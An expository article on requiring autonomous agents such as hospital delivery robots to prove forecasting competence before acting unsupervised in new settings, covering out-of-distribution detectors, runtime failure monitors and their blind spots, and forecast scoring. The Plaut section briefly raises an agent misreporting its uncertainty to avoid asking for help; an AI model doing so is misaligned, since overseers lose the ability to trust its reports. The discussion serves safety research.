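# Requiring demonstrated predictive competence before an agent acts in an unfamiliar setting

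## What the requirement says and what it rests on

An autonomous system that works well in one place may work badly in another, because its builders could train and test it on only some of the conditions it will meet. Delivery robots, driverless cars and programs that operate a company's software all face this problem in new surroundings. One proposed remedy is to have the system first observe the new surroundings and predict what will happen there, while someone checks its predictions against events. The system may act alone only once its predictions have been accurate enough.

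Such systems are agents. An agent is a system that chooses actions which change its surroundings, and its environment is everything that it can affect or that can affect it. One sentence states the requirement:

> Before an agent takes a given class of actions unsupervised in an environment unlike those it was trained and tested in, it must record forecasts of what will happen there, including what actions of that class would cause. Someone other than the agent must score the forecasts against events, and the agent may act unsupervised only if the scores reach a threshold that the assessor fixed beforehand for that class.

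Under a rule of this form, an agent may not act until the required evidence exists. Until then, the agent uses its fallback, which may be to stop, take a known safe action or ask a person.

### A delivery robot changes hospitals

Suppose a delivery robot has carried medicines and blood samples around one hospital for two years, and its owner now moves it to another. Most of the details in this hypothetical case come from field reports.

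The robot has a policy, a rule that uses what it has observed so far to choose its next action, such as turning left, calling the lift or waiting. Its developers shaped that rule in the old hospital's corridors. The difference between the situations the robot met there and those it will meet in the new building is called a distribution shift. The robot may also have a world model, a component that predicts what will happen next in its environment, usually given some action. Commercial hospital robots have begun to include one. The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026) describes a world model that the manufacturer trains on the experience of its fleet, which has worked in more than 25 hospitals. After the move, the robot's policy and any world model it has will still be based partly on facts about the old hospital.

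Hospitals differ most obviously in their lifts and distances. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots in five layouts, including one with routes 60 percent longer than the original, one with no lift travel, and one where every trip needed a lift. All five were variations on a single real network and, according to the paper, do not amount to validation across independent hospitals. Doors also cause trouble. *Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022) describes a field test at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, where the robot had to pass two doors between intensive care and the hallway. One opened with a key card and the other with a wave of the hand, so the engineers had to build motorised devices to trigger them.

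Staff habits are harder to learn from a floor plan. Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, interviewed 26 employees of a Danish hospital where robots hauled carts through the basement. The hospital had not run a pilot. People left boxes in the narrow hallways, and robots that could not get around them stopped and waited, sometimes while their batteries ran down. The slow robots also held up porters, who switched them off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. Habits can differ even within one building. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, found that staff in one unit welcomed a delivery robot while staff in another resented the same robot, depending on workload and how much it interrupted them.

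Emergency procedures also differ. UNC Health Care's *The TUG robots are coming* (2018) tells staff to treat the robots as carts when the fire alarm sounds and to move them out of exit passageways. California's guidance, as presented in Timmins's *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals* (2023), relies more on the robots themselves. The hospital must show how they will drive to holding rooms, what they will do in a lift that the alarm has recalled, and how they will avoid opening a fire door where a detector has gone off. A robot that learned under the UNC procedure would predict that a person will come and push it aside, which may not happen under California's.

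These differences suggest what the robot would have to forecast before it moves by itself.

| Feature | Forecast about the surroundings | Forecast about the robot's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Lifts | How long a call takes at half past seven on a weekday morning | How often a patient's bed will have to wait if the robot takes a lift at that hour |
| Floors and doors | Which corridors the meal carts will block in the evening | Whether the robot will clear the pharmacy door before it shuts |
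| Staff habits | When a ward will have nobody free to unload | How soon someone will answer its call for help, and which other task will slip |
| Emergency routines | Which doors close and which lifts return to the ground floor in an alarm | Whether its route to the holding room will leave the exits clear |

The robot can make the forecasts in the middle column in shadow mode, in which its software runs on live data and stores its outputs without affecting the building. Some outcomes in the right-hand column appear only once the robot moves, so it may need short supervised trips to supply them. Robots already get a settling-in period. WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'* describes two new robots at a Delaware hospital that were still mapping the floors before operating autonomously. Such a map is useful for locating walls but contains little information about the porters.

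### Forecaster, forecasts, threshold, permission

The closest earlier framing, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists three candidates for predicting how an AI system will perform: people, the system itself, and a separate model trained on test results. Under the requirement, the agent itself must make the predictions, because the purpose is to find out whether the knowledge it will act on fits the new building. If a consultant forecast lift traffic very accurately, that would show that the traffic is predictable, but not whether the robot is competent.

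This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a system's choices may not follow from the forecasts it states. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence shifted language-model agents' stated probabilities by only 3 points but their decisions by 48. An assessor who scored only the probabilities would have missed this failure. So either the forecasts must come from the same model that the policy uses to choose actions, or the assessor must check separately that the actions follow from the forecasts.

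*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is mostly about forecasting success, such as whether the car will arrive safely or the answer will be correct. The requirement instead covers forecasts of the surroundings and of how actions affect them. A robot might correctly forecast that nineteen of its next twenty trips will succeed, yet have no information about why the other one fails. That figure could become useless when the kitchen changes its timetable. Forecasts about lifts, doors and people are a better test of the knowledge the robot would need for a trip it has never made.

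How good the forecasts must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Roughly, events that the robot gives a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time, and its forecasts should also distinguish busy hours from quiet ones. But a good forecasting score cannot be the only condition for acting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out that a system which always fails is perfectly predictable. A robot that correctly foresaw blocking the lift on every trip would pass a test of forecasting alone. The paper therefore describes a "validity envelope", the largest range of situations in which expected performance is at least ω and prediction error is at most σ. The requirement deals with something like σ, and a separate safety standard has to supply ω.

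A gate can look effective just because the agent acts less, so anyone who credits a gate with better behaviour needs a control that acts equally often. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, replayed 33,079 transport requests from a German university hospital in a simulation. One dispatcher forecast the staff time that each robot trip would take up, and another ignored it. The forecasts cut urgency-weighted lateness by 0.163 minutes per request. But when Siwek and Świetlicka sent robots out at random, at the same rates as the two dispatchers, they found that nearly all of that gain came from sending fewer robots. The evidence for forecasting was better in a comparison at equal numbers of robot trips, where the dispatcher that ignored staff time did worse by 0.090 minutes per request because it gave urgent deliveries to robots while the people needed for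 the handovers were busy. Transport by people alone still had the lowest average lateness.

Permission is granted separately for each kind of task. Good forecasts of corridor traffic at night might justify allowing empty runs between midnight and five in the morning, while lifts, daytime deliveries and urgent blood samples would each need separate evidence. The conditions on each permission would resemble what vehicle engineers call an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, speed and time of day for which they designed an automated system. Permission should probably also expire, because evidence of competence can become outdated. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that people working with a robot had fewer task failures when it reported its expected competence in advance. Those tasks were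 short and simple, and the paper warns that in longer work such a report "can quickly become stale".

### Confidence scores, certificates and track records

Some agents already state a confidence with every action, which is easy to mistake for the requirement. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a language-model agent attaches a number *c* to each step *t*, and the aim is that

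*c*ₜ ≈ P(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ),

where *h*ₜ is everything that has happened so far and *Y* is 1 if the whole task succeeds. The number arrives at the moment of acting, and in an unfamiliar building nobody yet knows what it is worth.

Statistical methods can back such scores with a conditional guarantee. *CPNav* (2026), a system for robots that search for an object in unfamiliar places, discards every candidate action whose score falls below a threshold. For a chosen error rate α, it guarantees with probability at least 1 − α that the correct action stays on the list at every step. This holds if the episodes used to set the threshold and the new episodes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. New rooms of the same general kind may meet this condition, but a hospital with different lifts, staff and alarm rules may not, and one can't tell from the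 scores alone. An assessor could gather part of the evidence the requirement calls for by collecting a few weeks of scores in the new hospital and comparing them with outcomes.

A certificate that covers a product once and for all has the opposite fault, because it ignores the new setting. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that regulators approve pairs of a use and a context, and keep revising the list. The paper describes a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. This rarely happens in a suburb, but concrete buildings in a city weaken the signal, so the drone is more likely to land on a delivery robot below. Under the proposal, such a system would move from the laboratory to closely supervised trials designed to find hard cases, and then to monitored use, much as drug regulators widen the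 approval of a medicine. Meeting the requirement could count as one kind of evidence for adding a pair to the list. The paper's own evidence consists mainly of formal models and tests of how the system behaves, rather than forecasts that the system makes.

The robot's two good years in its old hospital are limited evidence of how it will act in a new one, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains why in formal terms. An agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions can be accurate in the environment where it trained and wrong in a new one. An observer cannot easily predict this, because different world models can produce the same behaviour. One robot might expect doors to open when it arrives, while another expects them to open when a porter presents a badge. If a porter was always there, the two robots have identical records. According to the paper, if an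 agent is competent and chooses optimally, its past behaviour narrows its future actions to a range but does not identify a single one. The robots' forecasts about when the new doors will open would reveal the difference between them before either got stuck.

### Where the idea comes from

The requirement appears to have no single founding text. It draws on learning theory for the question of when a learner has seen enough to predict reliably, and on vehicle approval for the practice of tying permission to stated conditions. Work in robotics is more directly relevant. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, designed a check for a robot that looks for people in an office building. The robot compares its current camera image with places it has seen before. If none is similar enough, it asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer.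 In their demonstration, on recorded images, the person judged it competent in corridors, where people stood in plain view, and incompetent in a lab room, where desks and chairs hid them. On a second pass the robot had both answers and did not need to ask. But it never had to predict anything about the lab room, because the person had told it that it was incompetent there.

Two recent papers on software agents use prediction in ways similar to the requirement, but in games and controlled test environments. The agent in *Schema* (2026) writes a program that predicts the result of each action in an unknown game, and the surrounding software cancels the rest of the plan at the first wrong prediction. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) studies agents that probe an environment to correct their world models. *Schema* lets its agent learn by acting from the start, which is tolerable when a mistake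 means losing a life in a game.

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a recent research agenda by Plaut at the University of California, Berkeley, is close to the requirement in its reasoning. Plaut starts from the point that a system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or nobody would have deployed it. If it then behaves badly in use, a likely cause is some difference between the two settings. He gives the example of neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He allows for exceptions, such as faults that were present in training but too rare for anyone to notice, and harm that arises when several individually safe agents interact.

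Plaut proposes that the agent should detect when it is uncertain or in an unfamiliar situation, ask for help, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. He considers three alternatives and finds each incomplete. Developers could try to train the system on every situation, but new ones keep arising. They could try to build a system that always generalises correctly, but sometimes the training data do not contain the answer. If a coffee-making robot has only worked on a clear counter, for example, its experience does not settle whether breaking a vase on the counter is good, bad or neutral. Finally, people could supervise every action, but they are too few and too slow.

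There is better evidence that agents can be made cautious than that they can detect unfamiliar situations. In the video game CoinRun, Plaut and his collaborators used an agent that had learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. When they let the agent hand control to a mentor, some of the more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help at random. Across 12 language models and 144 simulated tasks, an instruction to quit when the model could not rule out harm raised safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Plaut notes that he did not test a prompt that urged safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not account for all of the safety gain.

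He also considers the objection that a badly motivated agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He concedes that it probably would, but says he intends his approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such agents afterwards. Having an outside assessor score the agent's predictions partly answers the objection, because the assessor can check a forecast about tomorrow's lift traffic more easily than an agent's report that it feels sure.

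However, Plaut asks for caution and never for a test of forecasts. In his framework, an agent stops being cautious when a mentor has shown it what to do or when careful trials have shown that a region is safe. The requirement would add a record of accurate predictions as a third reason to stop. The agent would still need a mentor, because accurate predictions don't tell it what people care about. The coffee robot might correctly predict that its arm will knock the vase to the floor without knowing whether anyone minds. The CoinRun agent easily got past walls and gaps but went to the wrong place. In the new hospital, a delivery robot that can predict to the minute when a nurse will answer its call still needs someone to tell it which deliveries are worth interrupting her for.

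## How an agent or its overseer can tell that a setting is unfamiliar

When the delivery robot moves to another hospital, its owner knows that the building is new. But the owner may not know that painters redid a corridor over the weekend or that cleaners waxed a floor overnight. The requirement applies only in unfamiliar settings, so either the robot's software has to detect such changes or somebody has to decide beforehand which conditions count as familiar.

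### Repainted corridors and waxed floors

Distribution shift includes at least three kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of typed characters replacing handwritten ones. In semantic novelty, something appears of a kind that was absent from training, such as an aeroplane shown to a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog". In changed dynamics, the same action in the same apparent situation has a different effect. This means a change in P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability of each next observation *s*′ given the agent's current observation *s* and action *a*. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) treats changed dynamics as a separate detection problem.

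A repainted corridor is a covariate shift, because the robot's camera images differ from any it has stored but it still needs the same distance to stop. A newly waxed floor is the reverse if the camera can't detect the shine, because the images stay the same but the robot travels further after the same braking command. A floor-scrubbing machine would be a semantic novelty in a hospital where the robot has only encountered people, beds and carts. The robot might mistake it for a cart and wait for somebody to push it away.

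These categories depend partly on the robot's sensors. If the robot had a wheel-slip sensor, its inputs would change on the waxed floor too. And if the new paint were so dark that the depth sensor could no longer detect the wall, the robot might start hitting it even though the wall had not moved. Still, the two cases show why looking new is a poor definition of unfamiliar, because the robot's old evidence about stopping distances remains valid in the repainted corridor but not on the waxed floor.

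### Four ways to compute a score

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection methods flag inputs or situations unlike the training data. Most compute a score at each moment and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, which engineers set using data from ordinary operation.

One common score is a distance. A neural network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, its features. Engineers compute the mean μ of the training images' features and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A new image with features *x* then gets the score

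*z* = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ),

the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is high when the image differs from the average in a way that training images rarely do.

How well a distance score detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the network's features. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and the distance score reached an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaus and colleagues also found that detection of semantic novelty was near chance. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of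 unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so engineers would have to know in advance what the robot would meet in order to choose the right features.

To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several networks on different random samples of the same data and compute the spread of their predictions. The predictions mostly agree where training data were plentiful and tend to scatter where data were sparse. The score doesn't use the actual outcome, so it would be low on the waxed floor if every network predicted the same wrong stopping distance.

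Random network distillation uses two neural networks to estimate how unfamiliar an observation is. Engineers give the first, *g*, random weights and never change them. They then train the second, *f*, to reproduce *g*'s outputs on familiar observations. These outputs are arbitrary and serve only as training targets. The score for an observation *o* is ‖*f*(*o*) − *g*(*o*)‖, the distance between the two outputs. It is small for observations like those *f* was trained on and usually larger for others.

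The remaining method measures unfamiliarity by prediction error. A model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's chosen action, and the error is the difference between that prediction and what the agent observes after acting. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) uses the agent's own world model for this and derives the alarm threshold from the spread of the model's predicted observations, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Of the four methods, this one is closest to the forecasting that an agent must do under the requirement.

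The methods should respond to the hospital cases roughly as follows.

| Score | Repainted corridor | Unknown scrubbing machine | Waxed floor that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | Probable false alarm | Alarm only if its features differ from those of carts and beds | No alarm until the robot slides into an odd position |
| Ensemble disagreement | Possible false alarm | Alarm if the networks treat it differently | No alarm while the networks agree |
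| Random network distillation | Probable false alarm | Alarm only if its features are new | No alarm until the robot slides into an odd position |
| Prediction error | False alarm if the model predicts images, less likely if it predicts positions | Alarm once it moves in an unexpected way | Alarm after the robot brakes |

Tests in simulation broadly support the last column. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary flights of a simulated lunar lander. They then ran 20 more flights for each of nine kinds of fault, introducing the fault a third of the way through each flight. When they shifted the recorded observations, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.997. When they scaled every movement of the lander, much as a change in mass or friction would, the best was a prediction-error detector at 0.927. The same detector was also the best when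 they scaled movements only while the main engine was firing, but it reached just 0.636. A floor that is slippery only under hard braking would present a similar problem.

In a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments. Their new detector, which checks how probable each step is both forwards and backwards in time, had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. That average covers only three faults in the observations and one stuck motor. It excludes changes such as altered friction because they made the simulations unstable in three of the six environments. The backward check added nothing, and the researchers recommend plain forward prediction, with the score averaged over the last 20 steps.

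Scores drift during a normal run, and when the researchers compared late scores with early ones, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to find a fault in fault-free runs. The researchers avoided this error by comparing each moment with the same moment of a normal run. A hospital could likewise compare Monday's breakfast rush with earlier Monday breakfasts.

### Recent monitors on robot arms

Robotics researchers mostly want to predict failure rather than detect unfamiliarity. An agent can succeed in an unfamiliar setting, and they consider it a mistake for a detector to stop an agent that would have succeeded.

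Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, measured how often detectors flag runs in which the policy succeeds. In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box, and the test boxes had sizes outside the training range. The policy succeeded in 41 percent of those runs. Three detectors based on feature distance, each using features from a different network, flagged all of the successful runs.

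Agia's own monitor, Sentinel, checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, regardless of how the scene looks. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Sentinel samples many plans at each step, measures how much they differ from the previous step's plans where the two overlap, and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold set from earlier successful runs. With the unfamiliar boxes, it raised an alarm in 99 percent of failed runs and 7 percent of successful ones.

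A policy can also fail by consistently following a bad plan, and the consistency check caught only 44 percent of such failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check video of the run for whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two checks caught 93 percent. The video check takes 14 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something. In 20 runs in which a real robot pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm.

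FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when two scores are both high over a short window of time. The first score measures novelty by applying random network distillation to the features that the policy uses. For the second, FIPER samples many possible next actions and measures how widely they scatter. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, after calibrating it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and ten for each real one.

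Averaged over the five tasks, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but also flagged 35 percent of successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.78. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but flagged 95 percent of successes. With a stricter threshold, it caught 72 percent of failures and flagged 16 percent of successes. The stricter version has a proven limit on the false-alarm rate, which the user can choose, but like CPNav's guarantee, it holds only under the conditions of the calibration runs. There is no such limit on missed failures.

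One of the real-world tasks resembles the waxed floor example. The robot had to fold a rope into a pretzel shape, and the researchers sometimes twisted the rope about its own axis, which changes how it bends. FIPER's balanced accuracy on this task was 0.85, compared with 0.72 for the novelty score alone. The researchers also varied the rope's starting position, so these figures don't measure how well either method detects the change in bending alone.

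*PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) most directly addresses the problem of the repainted corridor. It divides the camera image into patches and predicts each patch's features under normal operation, given the robot arm's planned movement. It ignores differences between the predicted and observed features that the robot's own motion explains, and counts the rest only if they persist and lie in the strip of the image through which the arm is about to pass. New clutter elsewhere on the table should therefore not count.

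PATCH was tested on 400 short recordings of two real robot arms, one folding a towel and the other placing a cup on a rack. The recordings included undisturbed work, irrelevant clutter, and both brief and lasting obstructions.

| Monitor | Alarms on irrelevant clutter | Alarms on brief obstructions | Lasting obstructions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | 78% | 90% | 99% |
| FIPER-style | 26% | 39% | 86% |
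| PATCH | 4% | 7% | 97% |

In live trials, the robots finished 17 of 20 disturbed tasks with PATCH and 6 of 20 with the FIPER-style monitor, which often failed to detect that an obstacle was gone. These results are strong, but the problem was narrow. The cameras were fixed in a calibrated workspace, whereas a delivery robot's camera moves around the building with it. All the disturbances were also visible. PATCH might miss an arm that skids, because it discounts the parts of the image where the robot itself should be moving.

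Another approach is to monitor the policy's internal activity. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) studies OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. On five simulated tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. Mahato and Ren recorded the activity of one layer at each step and fitted a simple classifier to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The classifier distinguished those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A measure of how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.496.

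There are good reasons to discount the 0.972. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the classifier on the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they say the result does not show prediction on new episodes. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689. Even with normal images, the classifier produced an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. They also changed the colours in the simulation, much as repainting a corridor would, and recorded no failures in 100 attempts. This is weak evidence that OpenVLA tolerates colour changes, because the same policy oddly failed 43 times with unaltered images.

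All of these monitors watch a run that is already under way, whereas some others score a proposed action before the agent takes it.

### When no detector can learn the difference

Some of these failures would remain with any amount of data. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that has examples from the familiar setting only. They prove that if the familiar and unfamiliar inputs may have any distribution at all, no algorithm can always approach the best available rule for telling them apart as the examples accumulate.

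The argument turns on overlap. Suppose a fraction α of the inputs in use are unfamiliar. A rule *h* that labels each input then has the error

*R*(*h*) = (1 − α) *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) + α *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*),

where *R*ᵢₙ is its error on familiar inputs and *R*ₒᵤₜ its error on unfamiliar ones. Since α is unknown, learning can succeed only if

min *R*(*h*) = (1 − α) min *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) + α min *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*)

for every α, which means that a single rule can do about as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. Always answering "familiar" makes *R*ᵢₙ zero, and always answering "unfamiliar" makes *R*ₒᵤₜ zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But if some inputs can come from either source, every rule gets some of them wrong, and the left-hand side is above zero. The best answer for the ambiguous inputs depends on how common unfamiliar ones are, and the training data contain no information about that.

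A waxed floor is an extreme case for a detector that receives only still images, because its images are indistinguishable from those of an unwaxed floor. More photographs will not help, but adding the braking command and the distance travelled will, because the same command produces different stopping distances on the two floors.

Fang and colleagues show that even without the overlap, learning can fail for standard neural networks unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a stronger version that applies to rules of any form. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar, and nothing in the examples shows which one is right.

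Garov and Chaudhuri also show that it is enough for every unfamiliar input to lie more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. This justifies using feature distance only if the gap exists, which nobody can check from the training data.

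Detectors that reduce each input to one number have a separate limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, whenever different inputs can share a score, some changed distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the original. The detector raises alarms no more often under that change than in normal operation. Using several scores leaves fewer such changes undetectable, and Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

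### Boundaries that people declare in advance

An overseer can avoid part of the problem by writing down what counts as familiar before the agent starts. Vehicle engineers do this with the operational design domain. If a driverless car's domain is a named district, in dry weather, at up to 40 miles per hour, then snow is outside it, even if the software's confidence stays high on a snowy street. Nobody has to infer the boundary from data, and an outsider can check it. However, the domain covers only conditions that somebody thought to list and that the car or its operator can measure.

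Regulators sometimes accept a model's prediction of a chemical's properties, such as its toxicity to fish, in place of a laboratory test. The principles that OECD countries adopted for such models in 2004 include "a defined domain of applicability". The developer has to state which chemicals the model can reliably make predictions for, often by giving ranges of properties such as molecular weight and listing the structural fragments in the training set. A user can then check whether a new molecule falls within that domain before relying on the prediction.

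Developers usually calculate this domain from training data, so it shares the weakness of feature distance. Two nearly identical molecules can differ greatly in their biological effect, which chemists call an activity cliff, so a new molecule can closely resemble those in the training data and still behave differently. OECD guidance from 2007 therefore also discusses whether the new chemical acts by the mechanism that the model assumes.

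The delivery robot's declared boundary might list the mapped corridors, floor surfaces, lift models and hours of work. The second hospital is then unfamiliar by definition, and the robot's owner can't avoid the requirement by arguing that the corridors look much the same. The boundary could also account for maintenance by excluding a corridor whenever cleaners wax it, until somebody has compared the robot's forecasts of its stopping distance with the actual distances.

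Detectors would cover changes that nobody reported. They can be more sensitive here than when they trigger emergency stops, because a false alarm about new paint only leads to a short round of forecasts that the robot should pass, while a missed patch of wax could lead to a collision. Prediction error is the best score for detecting the wax, but it can't reveal the wax until the robot has braked on it at least once, so somebody has to make sure the robot first does so at low speed in an empty corridor.

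## What counts as a good forecast

Once the delivery robot's owner classes the second hospital as unfamiliar, the robot starts recording forecasts for an assessor to score. Many of these forecasts are probabilities, such as a 20 percent chance that carts will block a certain corridor at half past five. One outcome can't show that such a forecast was wrong, because events with a 20 percent chance sometimes happen. The assessor needs many forecasts and a rule for scoring them together.

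### Two calibrated forecasters

A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. Let *F* be the stated probability, and let *Y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration means that

P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = *f*) = *f*

for every value *f* that the forecaster uses. In practice, assessors group similar forecasts and compare the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency.

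Suppose a corridor is blocked on 200 of 1,000 occasions. Forecaster A puts the probability of a blockage at 0.2 every time. Forecaster B puts it at 0.8 on 200 occasions, and the corridor is blocked on 160 of them. B puts it at 0.05 on the other 800, and the corridor is blocked on 40 of those. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only B's forecasts help to decide when to send a robot.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does distinguish them. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over *N* forecasts:

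BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. For the corridor, the scores are

A: 0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.16

B: 0.2 × [0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²] + 0.8 × [0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05²] = 0.07.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split this score into three parts, BS = REL − RES + UNC. Let *n*ₖ be the number of times the forecaster states the value *f*ₖ, *o*ₖ the frequency of the event on those occasions, and *o* its frequency overall. Then

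REL = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ (*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

RES = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ (*o*ₖ − *o*)²

UNC = *o* (1 − *o*).

REL, or reliability, measures calibration error, so despite its name a low value is good. RES, or resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from occasions when it is not. UNC is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which no forecaster can change.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
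|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

An assessor who required only calibration would therefore admit A, who cannot tell a blocked corridor from a clear one.

A badly calibrated forecaster can also be more useful than a well-calibrated one. The Alignment Forum's *Calibration* compares a person who is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time with one who is 99 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. The second person is overconfident but has the better Brier score, about 0.10 against 0.24.

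The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating their true beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest when *q* = *p*. A forecaster can pass a separate test of calibration by strategically stating probabilities that differ from their true beliefs.

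### Comparison with a simple reference

A Brier score means little until one knows how common the event is. If the corridor were blocked only 2 percent of the time, a forecaster who always said 0.02 would score about 0.02 with no more insight than A. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026), which forecasts the spread of new words, the Brier score rose from 0.067 to 0.115 when the forecasting model's assumptions were wrong, but calibration error was negligible in both cases. The score rose because the events had different base rates and the forecasts had lost information.

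The usual remedy is a skill score,

skill = 1 − BS / BS(reference),

where the reference is often a forecaster who always states the base rate. A then has a skill of zero and B of 0.56. A negative value means that the forecaster did worse than the reference.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested how well language models forecast from the wording of prediction-market questions alone, without searching for news. Four Claude models, since superseded, scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on questions that closed after June 2025. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, but always answering the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models' skill relative to the base rate was only 11 to 15 percent.

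The base rate is also an easy reference to beat in a hospital. If meal carts block the corridor at 5:30 every evening, anyone with the kitchen timetable can forecast better than A. A demanding assessor would score the robot against the timetable, because beating it would show that the robot had learned something nobody could have written down for it.

### Rare hazards and busy hours

An average score can hide poor forecasts of the events that matter most. Suppose a patient steps out in front of the robot on ten of 10,000 trips. A forecaster who always gives this a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001. Another assigns a probability of 0.5 on 20 trips, including all ten dangerous ones, and zero on the rest, for a score of 0.0005. If the assessor averages these forecasts with thousands of others about corridors and lifts, this small difference shrinks further. The Brier score also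 applies the same penalty for failing to predict a patient as for failing to predict a cart.

Scoring the hazard separately helps, since the forecaster who gives warnings then has a skill of about 50 percent and the other has none. But that comparison is based on ten events, and a few weeks of observation might not include any. For hazards this rare, the assessor may have to stage events.

Calibration can fail in a similar way. Suppose half of A's forecasts are for the night, when the corridor is blocked 5 percent of the time, and half are for the day, when the figure is 35 percent. A's constant 0.2 is calibrated overall and wrong in both halves. The assessor can require calibration within each situation *g*,

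P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = *f*, *G* = *g*) = *f*,

where *G* might be the time of day, the floor or the type of corridor. A can't meet this condition by stating a single number, so the check also forces a forecaster to have some resolution. The limit is data. With 20 forecasts per situation, a corridor that is blocked 20 percent of the time will show a frequency between 10 and 30 percent only about five times in six.

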